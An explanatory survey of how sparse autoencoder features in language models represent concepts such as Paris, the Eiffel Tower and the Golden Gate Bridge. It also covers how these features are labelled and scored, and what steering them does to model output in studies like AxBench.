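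It is therefore hard to single out one Paris feature or one France feature, even within one model. A dictionary's features can represent the word, the city, the country or everything French, and features with the same label may cover different parts of the subject.

### Following the Eiffel Tower through the layers

The Eiffel Tower also has many features. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and a set of published dictionaries covers seven of them. A search of those dictionaries turns up 19 features whose top examples clearly refer to the tower:

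| Layers | Eiffel Tower features |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 |
| 11, 15, 19 and 23 | 8 in total |
| 27 | 2 |

The count leaves out features for Paris, for towers or landmarks in general, and for word pieces such as "E" and "iff". It includes only features that someone could find and recognise, so the true number may be higher.

Features tend to correspond to the words in the input in early layers and to the upcoming output in late layers. This makes sense because the early layers have combined little information from different tokens, and the last layers must produce the prediction of the next token.

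In layer 3 of GPT-2 small, an old 12-layer model, feature 1668 has three labels on Neuronpedia, one of which is "references to the Eiffel Tower". But the tokens it promotes include "fficient", "nerg", "agle" and "tymology", which complete "efficient", "energy", "eagle" and "etymology", so it looks more like a feature for a capital E that begins a longer word. Another feature in the same dictionary, 11651, does seem to be about the tower. It promotes "Tower", "Towers" and "skysc", the beginning of "skyscraper", according to Neuronpedia, and feature 1668 fires four times as often.

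In the middle layers, the tokens a feature promotes may not show what it represents. The only clear Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B fires on 0.007 per cent of tokens, and its top examples clearly refer to the tower. Yet Neuronpedia's list of its promoted tokens includes "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", all with scores of only about 0.07. The feature can still affect the answer through the later layers, which the calculation of these scores leaves out.

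By layer 28 of the same model's base version, the promoted tokens are easy to interpret again. Feature 143, which Neuronpedia labels "locations and landmarks in Paris", promotes "Place", "Invalid", "Pig", "Sac", "Tro", "Luxembourg" and "Left", and slightly suppresses "French". The promoted tokens are probably the beginnings of names such as the Place de la Concorde, Les Invalides, Pigalle, Sacré-Cœur, the Trocadéro, the Luxembourg Gardens and the Left Bank. The feature seems to prepare the model to name somewhere in Paris.

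Another late feature, 16628 in layer 25, is narrower than its label. The label is famous landmarks, particularly in Paris, but Neuronpedia shows that the feature promotes "Notre", "cathedral", "roof", "restoration" and "firefighters". These words fit Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire much better than they fit the Eiffel Tower.

Features only tend to progress from representing words in early layers to predicting output in later ones. GPT-2's Paris feature is in an early layer, but Neuronpedia's list for it has "Hilton" at the top, with "ienne", "Attacks" and "iens" further down. Most of these could follow "Paris", as in "Paris Hilton" or "Parisienne", so the feature both responds to a word and helps predict what comes next. It may cover the person as well as the city.

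### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A page of this kind can suggest what a feature responds to, but further tests are needed to measure how reliably it responds. The landmark feature with the most thorough published tests is the Golden Gate Bridge feature from the largest of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. It became famous when Anthropic used it to steer the model's answers.

Templeton and colleagues first checked the Golden Gate Bridge feature's specificity, meaning that the concept is present whenever the feature fires. They took about 1,000 cases in which it fired and asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the text matched the description "the Golden Gate Bridge", from 0 (the text was irrelevant) to 3 (the feature had cleanly identified the bridge). Where the feature fired strongly, the ratings were consistently high, and almost all the text referred to the bridge. Where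 it fired weakly, the text was sometimes about other bridges, other monuments or other sights in San Francisco.

The weak activations have several possible explanations. Activation strength might represent how confident the model is that the bridge is relevant, or how central an example the text is. The dictionary might have failed to separate the bridge from related concepts, or overlapping directions might be interfering with each other. The description could also be slightly wrong. Templeton and colleagues don't determine which explanation is right, but they point out that strong activations affect the model's behaviour most. Setting very weak ones to zero can improve specificity while hardly affecting the reconstruction, which is another reason to prefer an autoencoder with a threshold, such as JumpReLU.

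Sensitivity, meaning whether a feature fires whenever its concept is present, was harder to test because it is difficult to assemble an unbiased sample of everything anyone might write about a bridge. As a basic check, "Scaling Monosemanticity" used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in parentheses removed. In every example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary, so it can't simply be detecting the English name.

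It also fires on pictures of the bridge, even though Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on text. The model can process images, and it apparently uses a similar direction for the bridge whether it reads about it or sees it. This is better evidence that the feature corresponds to a concept than more English examples would be, because the autoencoder's training didn't reward it for responding to images.

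Templeton and colleagues chose the feature partly because it was easy to interpret, and they warn that it is not representative of the whole dictionary. However, when they compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, they found the features significantly more interpretable on average. The features also didn't simply duplicate individual neurons. For 82 per cent of a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, the most similar neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the feature.

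In this work, the Eiffel Tower activates a broader feature from the smallest Claude dictionary. That feature fires on many kinds of famous sights, including the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge.

### From Dallas to Austin

To explain how a model gets from "City of Light" to "Paris", we need to know which features influence which, not just have a list of features for one activation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced these influences for a different question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or has memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

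Lindsey and colleagues took their features from a cross-layer transcoder, not a sparse autoencoder. The transcoder had 30 million features across the model, and each one could affect its own MLP layer and every later one. They used it to build a substitute for the model on this one prompt, keeping the original attention patterns and adding terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, and removed the unimportant features. The result is an attribution graph, a map of the influences leading to the answer.

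Grouping similar features by hand reveals two main routes. In one, Dallas features activate Texas features. In the other, features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the model name a capital. Together, the two routes lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the model seems to reason in two steps and use a memorised association at the same time.

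The graph describes a substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. If the answer had depended only on the shortcut, swapping the state features would have made no difference. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but some of these required activating the new features more strongly.

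Some of the effects on other features follow automatically from how the interventions work, so Lindsey and colleagues rely more on the changes in the model's answers. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results. But they say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even the successful cases capture a small part of what the model does.

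*ADAG* (2026) uses the same question. It automatically labels groups of a model's internal components and lists the probabilities of different answers for each group, apparently after suppressing it. For many groups, "Austin" keeps a probability of about 95 per cent. For a group labelled "capital city first token", the most likely answer is "Texas", at 93.4 per cent. For "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" falls to 52.7 per cent, and "Oklahoma", presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", rises to 22.1 per cent. In the last two cases, as in the tests on Claude, the model seems to lose either the instruction to name a capital or the information about which state it needs.

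*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared features at different depths by swapping names in prompts, such as Dallas for Oakland. Early features, at layer 6.3 on average, carried over from one prompt to the other in 64 per cent of cases. Features that promoted a particular answer were at layer 16.4 on average, which fits the tendency for late features to anticipate the output.

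Individual features are often less tidy than their group names suggest. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), the features under the label "capital" for the Dallas prompt include one that fires on the word mainly in its financial sense, as in loans and raising capital. It was active on a question about a city, presumably because the word is the same. Another fires on small words such as "in", "from" and "the" before the name of a place, and promotes "Washington", "Beijing" and "Canberra".

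Finding these steps may not even require learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 paper, found small sets of ordinary MLP neurons that carry out steps such as going from a city to its state. So a Texas step exists whether or not we use the transcoder, but the transcoder's way of dividing it into features might not be the only good one.

Readers can explore a Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B on Neuronpedia. The nearest published counterpart for Paris seems to be a graph for the same model in *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 47.1 per cent. With the invented "Glorpnax Tower" in its place, the most likely next word is "the", at 70.9 per cent, so the prediction depends on the name of the tower. Because the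 prompt names the Eiffel Tower, this graph can't show whether the Eiffel Tower features fire when the model has to infer Paris without that clue, but a graph of the City of Light prompt could.

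## How does a feature get its name, and how far can the name be trusted?

An autoencoder only numbers its features, so a label such as "the city of Paris" for feature 16594 is a guess added later. The label may fail to predict which texts make the feature fire, or it may predict them well but not describe how the feature affects the model's output. Most of the standard tests check only whether the label predicts when the feature fires.

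### From excerpts to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical labelling procedure. They ran a language model and its autoencoder on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature they chose 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which the feature fired, and listed how strongly it fired on each. They then asked another model, Llama 3.1 70B, to describe what the marked tokens had in common. They estimated that labelling a million features this way would cost $200.

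The labelling model gets no information about the feature beyond these excerpts, so the choice of excerpts affects the label. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, used only the 16 strongest examples for each of 36,864 features. Their prompt instructs GPT-5 mini to begin with "This neuron captures" and to be "concise but not too vague", but doesn't give it the option of answering that the examples have nothing in common. One of the resulting labels covers file extensions, abbreviations such as the M in "M.V.P.", and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal".

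### Testing a label

To test a label, researchers give it to a language model, called the scorer, along with passages that the labelling model did not receive. The scorer uses the label to predict how the feature behaves on those passages.

In simulation, the older of the two main tests, the scorer predicts the feature's strength on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. For example, if a feature's true strengths on "We flew to Paris in May" are 0, 0, 0, 8, 2 and 0, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 from the label "Paris", the correlation is 0.97, where 1 would be perfect. Simulation costs at least five times as much as detection, and researchers have traditionally run it only on passages where the feature fires. A test on only those passages can't show whether the label also fits many passages where the feature doesn't fire.

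In detection, the scorer predicts only whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. The table gives invented counts for a feature labelled "Paris".

| Passages | Number | Scorer predicts firing | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires, strongest quarter | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Feature fires, second quarter | 25 | 21 | 21 |
| Feature fires, third quarter | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Feature fires, weakest quarter | 25 | 8 | 8 |
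| Feature silent, random passages | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| Feature silent, passages about Paris or nearby subjects | 100 | 40 | 60 |

When the test uses all the firing passages and the random silent ones, the scorer is right 68 + 98 = 166 times out of 200, a detection score of 0.83. Guessing would score 0.5. If the test used only the strongest quarter of the firing passages, the scorer would get 96 per cent of those and 98 per cent of the random ones right, averaging 0.97. If it used all the firing passages but took the silent ones about Paris and nearby subjects, the score would be (68 + 60) / 200 = 0.64. The label is the same in all three cases, so a detection score means little unless we know which passages the test used.

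*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter version of the test. The passages where the feature fires cover the whole range of strengths, and some of the passages where it is silent activate a different feature with a similar direction. The test passages also come from different articles than the excerpts used for labelling, and two language models test each other's labels.

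Detection doesn't check whether the scorer can tell which tokens in a passage activate the feature. A related test called fuzzing checks this by marking tokens in each passage and having the scorer judge whether the marks are correct. Paulo and colleagues compared the tests with human ratings of 81 labels. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so the automatic scores agree only moderately with people's ratings.

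### Two labels for one feature

Neuronpedia can show conflicting labels for the same feature. Feature 5990 belongs to a dictionary trained on GPT-2 small's activations from just before the first layer. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled it "the word 'Paris' in various contexts", but GPT-4o mini labelled it "instances of a specific suffix or word pattern".

The promoted tokens suggest that the suffix label is closer. The top token is "ais", which scores 4.83, compared with 1.26 for "ois", and "Paris" isn't in the top ten. Before the first layer, an activation contains only the token's own vector and information about its position, so the feature can't depend on the surrounding words. GPT-2 also uses the same token vectors for its input and its output, so a feature at this point should mostly promote the token it fires on. So this one probably fires on the word piece "ais", which could come from "Calais"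 or "Beauvais". But the suffix label doesn't name the suffix, so a scorer could hardly use it to predict where the feature fires.

Feature 5521, from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, has labels that seem to have even less in common. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini's label is "references to historical treaties and agreements", while Claude Haiku 4.5's is foreign-language text, particularly French. Both could describe the same excerpts if many of these were treaties in French. The feature fires on 0.193 per cent of tokens, or about 6,000 tokens in a sample the size of Neuronpedia's, so a few dozen excerpts show only a small part of its behaviour.

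The promoted tokens have nothing to do with treaties. They include the Dutch words for "customers" and "solution" and the Portuguese word for "stock", and only one of the top ten, "mécanique", is clearly French. "Particularly French" might therefore fit the texts that make the feature fire but poorly describe its effect on the output.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Labelling models are often given only a feature's strongest examples, which tend to be the easiest to interpret. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from these examples with labels written from examples of all strengths, using more than 500 features. The labels from the strongest examples were concise and good at ruling out passages where the feature was inactive, but they missed many of the weaker activations. The labels from examples of all strengths caught more of the weaker activations, but some were too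 broad to be useful.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature shows why it is hard to choose a name that is neither too narrow nor too broad. The feature also fires weakly on other sights, so "the Golden Gate Bridge" is too narrow, but "famous landmarks" would cover many passages where the feature doesn't fire.

### Coffee and coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, used their own texts to test labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They tried to reproduce the main results of "Scaling Monosemanticity" using Llama 3.1 8B and a published set of dictionaries with about 32,000 features per layer. They measured where features fired in short texts, then strengthened or weakened some of them to see how the model's output changed.

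They began with a feature that works well, feature 9463 in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. They also wrote sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee, from quantum physics to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse, and the feature's average strength rose with each level.

Other features did not fit their labels:

| Layer and feature | Label | What the tests found |
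|---|---|---|
| 29, 30028 | references to coffee | fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin" |
| 18, 6893 | the word "Morocco" and related concepts | fires on "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| 18, 14711 | exposure to hazards or influential experiences | also fires on exposure in photography |
| 18, 7546 | drinks, particularly wine and coffee | silent on "coffee" alone, but fires on "cup of poison" |
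| 15, 3179 | climate change and its impacts | fires on 96.67 per cent of tokens |

When Ronge and colleagues suppressed feature 30028, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature's effect therefore matched what it fired on, and its label was wrong about both. Ronge and colleagues argue that features for strings of letters undermine the claim that autoencoders find human concepts. But "the letters coff" would be a clear label, so the coffin case is better evidence against the labelling than against the feature. It's difficult to think of any useful label for the climate change feature, though, because it fires on almost every token.

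The labels were also a poor guide to how similarly labelled features differ. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee or cafés. For each one, the researchers chose ten words or phrases that fitted its label especially well, such as "Pinot Noir" for the wine and coffee feature. The intended feature was the one that responded most for only two of the five lists. Three features in layers 6, 19 and 29 share the label "references to coffee", but they fired on different parts of the same text about coffee.

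The study examined a small number of chosen features on short texts, so it can't show how common such errors are. Identical labels are common even when people write them. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) found only 235 different labels among those that experts had given to 722 features, with 101 features labelled "plural nouns". Some repetition is expected, because the features come from many layers of two models, and the same concept may well appear in several of them.

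Detection scores don't penalise a label for fitting more than one feature. If a dictionary had one feature for Paris as a tourist destination and another for Paris in the news, the label "Paris" could get a high score for both. McCann proposes asking the scorer to distinguish passages where only one of the features fires from passages where only the other does. On that test, the label "Paris" would do no better than chance. McCann has not yet tried the test on real labels.

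### How many labels are accurate?

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random features by hand. The features came from a dictionary of about 262,000 for layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, the same model, layer and dictionary size as for the "France, Paris, French things" feature. For 155 of the 200, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5 per cent of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. Good labels were more common among low-numbered features, as expected from Matryoshka training.

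The dictionary that contains feature 5521 seems to do better. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave three experts the examples for its features, along with labels from three language models. Each expert assigned between 85 and 106 features to final categories by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to all 16,384. An estimated 45 to 51 per cent of the features were well explained. Most of the rest fired on examples with no coherent pattern. These percentages are rough, because the classifier was much less accurate than the experts.

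Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the experts with a rule that used only automatic measures, including the label scores. They compared its results with a reference set of 233 features, which one of the researchers had categorised with help from a language model. The rule classified 58 per cent of the features with no coherent pattern as having a good explanation. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a single meaning.

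In both studies, the main problem was features without a clear pattern, and a better labelling model can't fix that. It can help with features that have a clear pattern but the wrong label.

### Methods that check their own labels

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write feature labels. Another model writes new texts from each label, and the researchers test the label by measuring how strongly the feature fires on those texts. Training favours the labels whose texts produce the strongest firing.

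One of their examples is feature 1943, from the same dictionary as feature 5521. Neuronpedia's label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text about an HTML template, written from that label, didn't make the feature fire. The new label mentions the Dart programming language and some of its libraries, and a text written from it made the feature fire at a strength of 135.54. The highest strength previously listed was about 81.

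The table shows the scores for one of the two layers of Gemma 2 9B that He and colleagues tested. All are percentages.

| Source of labels | New texts make the feature fire | Label fits inputs | Label fits effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labels | 27.8 | 70.3 | 57.3 |
| Neuronpedia with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4 | 86.3 | 63.0 |
| SAEExplainer | 54.5 | 84.3 | 72.3 |

Most of the improvement in the first column comes from using a stronger model to write the labels. SAEExplainer adds about another five points, but its labels fit the inputs slightly less well than Claude's. SAEExplainer's reward depends on the strongest firing a label produces, so a label can score well by listing words that trigger the feature, even if it's vague about where the feature stops firing.

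Meng and colleagues did their hand check for SAEVerbalizer, a method that needs no excerpts once trained. They add a feature's direction to the activations of a fine-tuned Gemma model while it completes the sentence "The target concept is:". The best version's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3 per cent of test features, compared with 1.6 per cent before fine-tuning.

That figure measures agreement, not accuracy, although Meng and colleagues first filtered out Neuronpedia's weaker labels. The judge also accepted broader, narrower and closely associated concepts as matches. In some disagreements, the new method's label fits better. For a feature that consistently fires most strongly on the word "forever", Neuronpedia has "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer gives "forever".

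A third approach uses an agent, a language model that chooses its own next steps. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built one that writes a label, tests it and revises it for up to ten rounds. To test a label, the agent writes texts that should make the feature fire and similar texts that should not. On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, its labels scored 82.1 per cent before any revision and 91.4 per cent after, on a measure that combines the results for both kinds of text. Labels from *SAGE* (2025), an earlier agent, scored 78.3 per cent. The new agent revises its labels to pass the same kind of test that produces the final score, so the gain may be smaller on a different test.

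It also uses about 760,000 language-model tokens per feature. Labelling every feature in one of Gemma Scope's smallest dictionaries would therefore take more than 12 billion tokens. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), which presents an agent that also chooses which features to study, describes the computation needed to check labels as an open problem.

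### When a feature fires and what it does

Some features are hard to describe by the texts they fire on but easy to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words to do with reputation. Its ordinary label had a detection score of only 0.6, because no simple description fits the texts that make it fire. To find such features, the researchers change a feature while the model is writing and test whether the resulting text makes a proposed description of the effect more likely. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than features with high ones. Discarding every feature with a poor fuzzing score would therefore lose some whose effects are easy to describe.

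Liu and colleagues' agent writes one label for the texts that make a feature fire and another for the words the feature promotes. For example, a feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B fires on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. The agent's labels for promoted words scored 66.7 per cent, compared with 27.8 per cent for an earlier method that doesn't revise its labels.

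Both labels passed their tests for 215 of the 250 features examined, and for 70.7 per cent of those the two labels had different meanings. Usually the meanings were related, as tourism and Malibu are. For 7 per cent they had no clear connection, as with a feature that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". So even if the label "Paris" perfectly predicted when a feature fires, turning that feature up might make the model write about something else.

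## What happens when the Eiffel Tower feature is turned up?

Researchers can change an activation along a feature's direction while the model runs, then read what the model writes. They call this steering, and it is a stronger test of a feature than watching when it fires. A feature could fire on every mention of the Eiffel Tower and still not affect the answer, because the autoencoder only has to describe the activation, which may contain information that no later layer uses. If changing the feature changes the answer, something in the later layers must respond to that direction.

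Researchers can also use steering to test a feature's label. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) give the example of a feature labelled "references to Paris". If the label is right, raising the feature's strength should make the model refer to Paris more often. Researchers can try this on prompts that don't normally activate the feature, so a success adds to the evidence from the texts used to choose the label.

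### Adding and clamping

There are two common ways to steer. In both formulas, x is the activation and d is the feature's direction.

Adding: x′ = x + αd

Clamping: x′ = x + (c − f)d

Adding pushes every activation by the same amount, α. Clamping brings the feature to the same strength, c, whatever its current strength, f.

In the invented example, the City of Light activation is (8, 4, 3), and the Eiffel Tower feature has strength 5 and direction (1, 0, 0). Clamping the feature to 20 adds 15 along that direction:

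(8, 4, 3) + 15 × (1, 0, 0) = (23, 4, 3)

In the omelettes activation, the same feature has a strength of 0 if the autoencoder uses thresholds, so clamping it to 20 adds 20. Adding 15 to the feature's strength in both activations would instead leave it at 20 in the first and 15 in the second.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe clamping in more detail in *Steering LLMs?*. They encode the activation, reconstruct it, and record the reconstruction error. Then they replace the strength of one feature, decode the new list of strengths, and add the error back. Everything except the changed feature cancels out, which leaves the short formula above. Bhalla and colleagues don't add the error back, so the model also loses whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce, and that alone may make its writing worse.

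Even with the error added back, steering one feature can affect others. Because the Eiffel Tower and France directions overlap, adding 15 units of the Eiffel Tower direction raises the activation's dot product with the France direction from 8 to 17. The encoder corrects for this overlap and still gives the France feature a value of 5, but the model's later layers might not make a similar correction.

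### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known case of steering uses the Golden Gate Bridge feature. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to ten times its highest natural strength, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a model steered this way, Golden Gate Claude, for about a day.

Turning up other features also had effects that matched their labels. When Templeton and colleagues turned up a feature for errors in code, the model invented an error message for code that had no bug. When they set the feature to a large negative value on code that did have a bug, the model predicted what the code would have produced without the bug. They consider such results compelling evidence that their labels match how the model uses the features. But these are selected examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often steering fails.

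### The Eiffel Tower Llama

In November 2025, a researcher living in Paris tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude using the Eiffel Tower and an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researcher chose feature 21576 in layer 15 from Llama's many Eiffel Tower features, on the common assumption that middle layers hold the most abstract concepts. The feature's highest recorded strength on ordinary text was 4.77.

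The first trials showed how hard it is to choose a strength. With 8 units of the feature added, Llama answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, and with 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. But when the prompt asked for ideas for starting a business, 8 units had no obvious effect, except perhaps a slight leaning towards French food and culture, while 11 produced a clear mention of the tower. Anthropic's range of five to ten times the natural maximum would have meant adding about 25 to 50 units, but anything above 20 almost always made Llama produce gibberish.

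To compare strengths systematically, the researcher had another language model grade each answer from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it referred to the Eiffel Tower, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

combined score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any grade is zero, the combined score is zero. A fluent answer that never mentions the tower therefore scores no better than gibberish.

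Activations in layer 15 typically have a length of about 15. The best steering strength was roughly half that, which is nearly twice the feature's highest natural strength. At much lower strengths, Llama behaved as usual, and at much higher ones, it wrote strings such as "E E E E E". The useful range was narrow, and even within it, steering worked on some prompts and failed completely on others.

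At the best strength, the steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency over 400 prompts. Its combined score averaged 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered Llama told to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer.

The average combined score of 0.44 is worse than the three separate averages suggest. An answer with no zeros has a combined score of at least 1, so at most 44 per cent of the answers avoided a zero. The rest, more than half, failed completely on at least one of the three questions.

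Clamping the feature instead of adding to it produced more references to the tower without lowering the other two grades. One possible explanation is that other features counteract the steering, and clamping offsets their effect. The steered model could produce contradictions such as "I'm the Eiffel Tower. No, actually I'm not," but nobody has yet looked for the features that might cause them. Penalising repeated words and making the choice of words less random improved fluency.

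The researcher then steered eight Eiffel Tower features at once, in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23, using an automatic search to set the strengths. Fluency and instruction following improved, but the concept grade fell slightly, and the combined score was only a little better than with one feature. The search may have missed the best settings because the scores were very noisy, or the features may be redundant, so that turning up one is enough. The features in layers 15 and 19 share several top examples, which supports the redundancy explanation.

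Using more features also has limited benefits in other tasks. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered two models with between 100 and 1,500 features at once, for example to make text more positive or less toxic. They ranked the features by statistics such as how differently they fired on wanted and unwanted outputs. Success rose quickly as they added features, then levelled off or fell. Some sets with randomly chosen lower-ranked features did better than the top-ranked set. Including features with similar directions helped, but usually by no more than two percentage points.

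### AxBench

The Eiffel Tower experiment took its scoring system from *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison. *AXBENCH* tested steering on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts were Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features. For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary instructions at 14 steering strengths. *AXBENCH* used half of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other half to score it. The table shows average combined scores, again out of 2.

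| Method | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Written instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from labelled examples | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Adding the autoencoder feature's direction | 0.165 |

Difference in means is the simplest way to find a direction. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used 144 examples written by a language model for less than a cent.

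Jørgensen and Hansen object that comparing autoencoder features with written instructions can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Difference in means doesn't have this advantage, and it still beat the autoencoder features.

The labels are a more serious problem. Bhalla and colleagues found that a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes made the model write about beans instead. Such a feature could steer well and still score zero for the labelled concept, so an AxBench score depends on the label as well as the feature. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the result. They also tried ignoring the labels and choosing, for each concept, the feature whose firing best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. The score was 0.157, slightly lower than before, so choosing features that detected the concept better did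 not improve steering.

Clamping scored 0.088 on AxBench, worse than adding, but it helped with the Eiffel Tower. The two experiments used different models, dictionaries and concepts, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

Bhalla and colleagues tested ten simple topics, including San Francisco, coffee and yoga, in four models. Written instructions again gave the best balance between mentioning the topic and staying coherent. One of the better steered answers began, "The coolest wildlife I've ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree." Written instructions had a particularly clear advantage when the researchers tried to make models answer English prompts in French.

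### Choosing better features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that AxBench steered with many features that respond to the input but have little useful effect on the output. For example, a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "primary". Turning it up strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes the word "hair", and turning it up produced a readable sentence about a girl with messy hair.

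Arad and colleagues looked for features that do affect the output by turning each one up on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measuring how much more likely the tokens it promotes became, which they call the output score. They then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B, with and without a minimum output score.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 1.075 | 1.072 |
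| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Autoencoder features in the original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All features in the repeated test | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe a nearly threefold improvement over the original results. Much of that gain appeared when they repeated the test without the filter, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the language model's grades vary. The filter raised the score by about 86 per cent in layer 20 and 21 per cent in layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered results. It also removes the concepts whose features fail it, so the last row apparently covers fewer and easier cases than the rows for written instructions and LoRA.

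The output score can probably miss useful features in middle layers. Llama's Eiffel Tower feature would likely get a low score because it promotes tokens unrelated to the tower, yet turning it up makes the model write about the tower.

Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels as well. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features in Gemma 2 9B that fired often on posts with a particular tag and rarely on others, and kept the best matches that also passed a minimum output score. They clamped each feature at a strength chosen for that feature. On AxBench's measures, these features did almost as well as LoRA but worse than written instructions.

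In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tested features picked by their published labels, and these usually steered the model poorly. The replies show that some features steer well if researchers check their effects before choosing them, and both findings can be true of the same dictionary.

Autoencoder features can also beat difference in means when researchers combine many of them. In both models that Liu, Wang and Zou tested, all four ways of selecting features did better than difference in means at making text more positive and less toxic. But with a hundred or more features in use, researchers can no longer attribute the effect to one named concept.

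Part of the difficulty is that features need different strengths. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest strength that raised a model's refusal rate by at least ten percentage points. They tested 300 features in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, chosen because they fired more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text. All 300 produced the increase, at a median strength of 5.

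Features with close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need a smaller push. The correlation between required strength and similarity to the nearest neighbour was only −0.27 on Llama, but required strength had a correlation of −0.55 with a related measure of crowding on Gemma 2 9B. Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing one direction also pushes its neighbours, which may promote the same behaviour. If so, some of the effect credited to a feature comes from its neighbours. They left measuring side effects for later work.

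### Does the model normally use the feature this way?

Adding enough of the Eiffel Tower direction makes Llama write about the tower, so the direction has a causal effect. It is harder to show that it has the same effect when nobody is steering the model. The strength that worked best was nearly twice the highest seen in ordinary text, and for the Golden Gate Bridge it was ten times the highest. Such unusual activations may affect the model in ways that its own never do.

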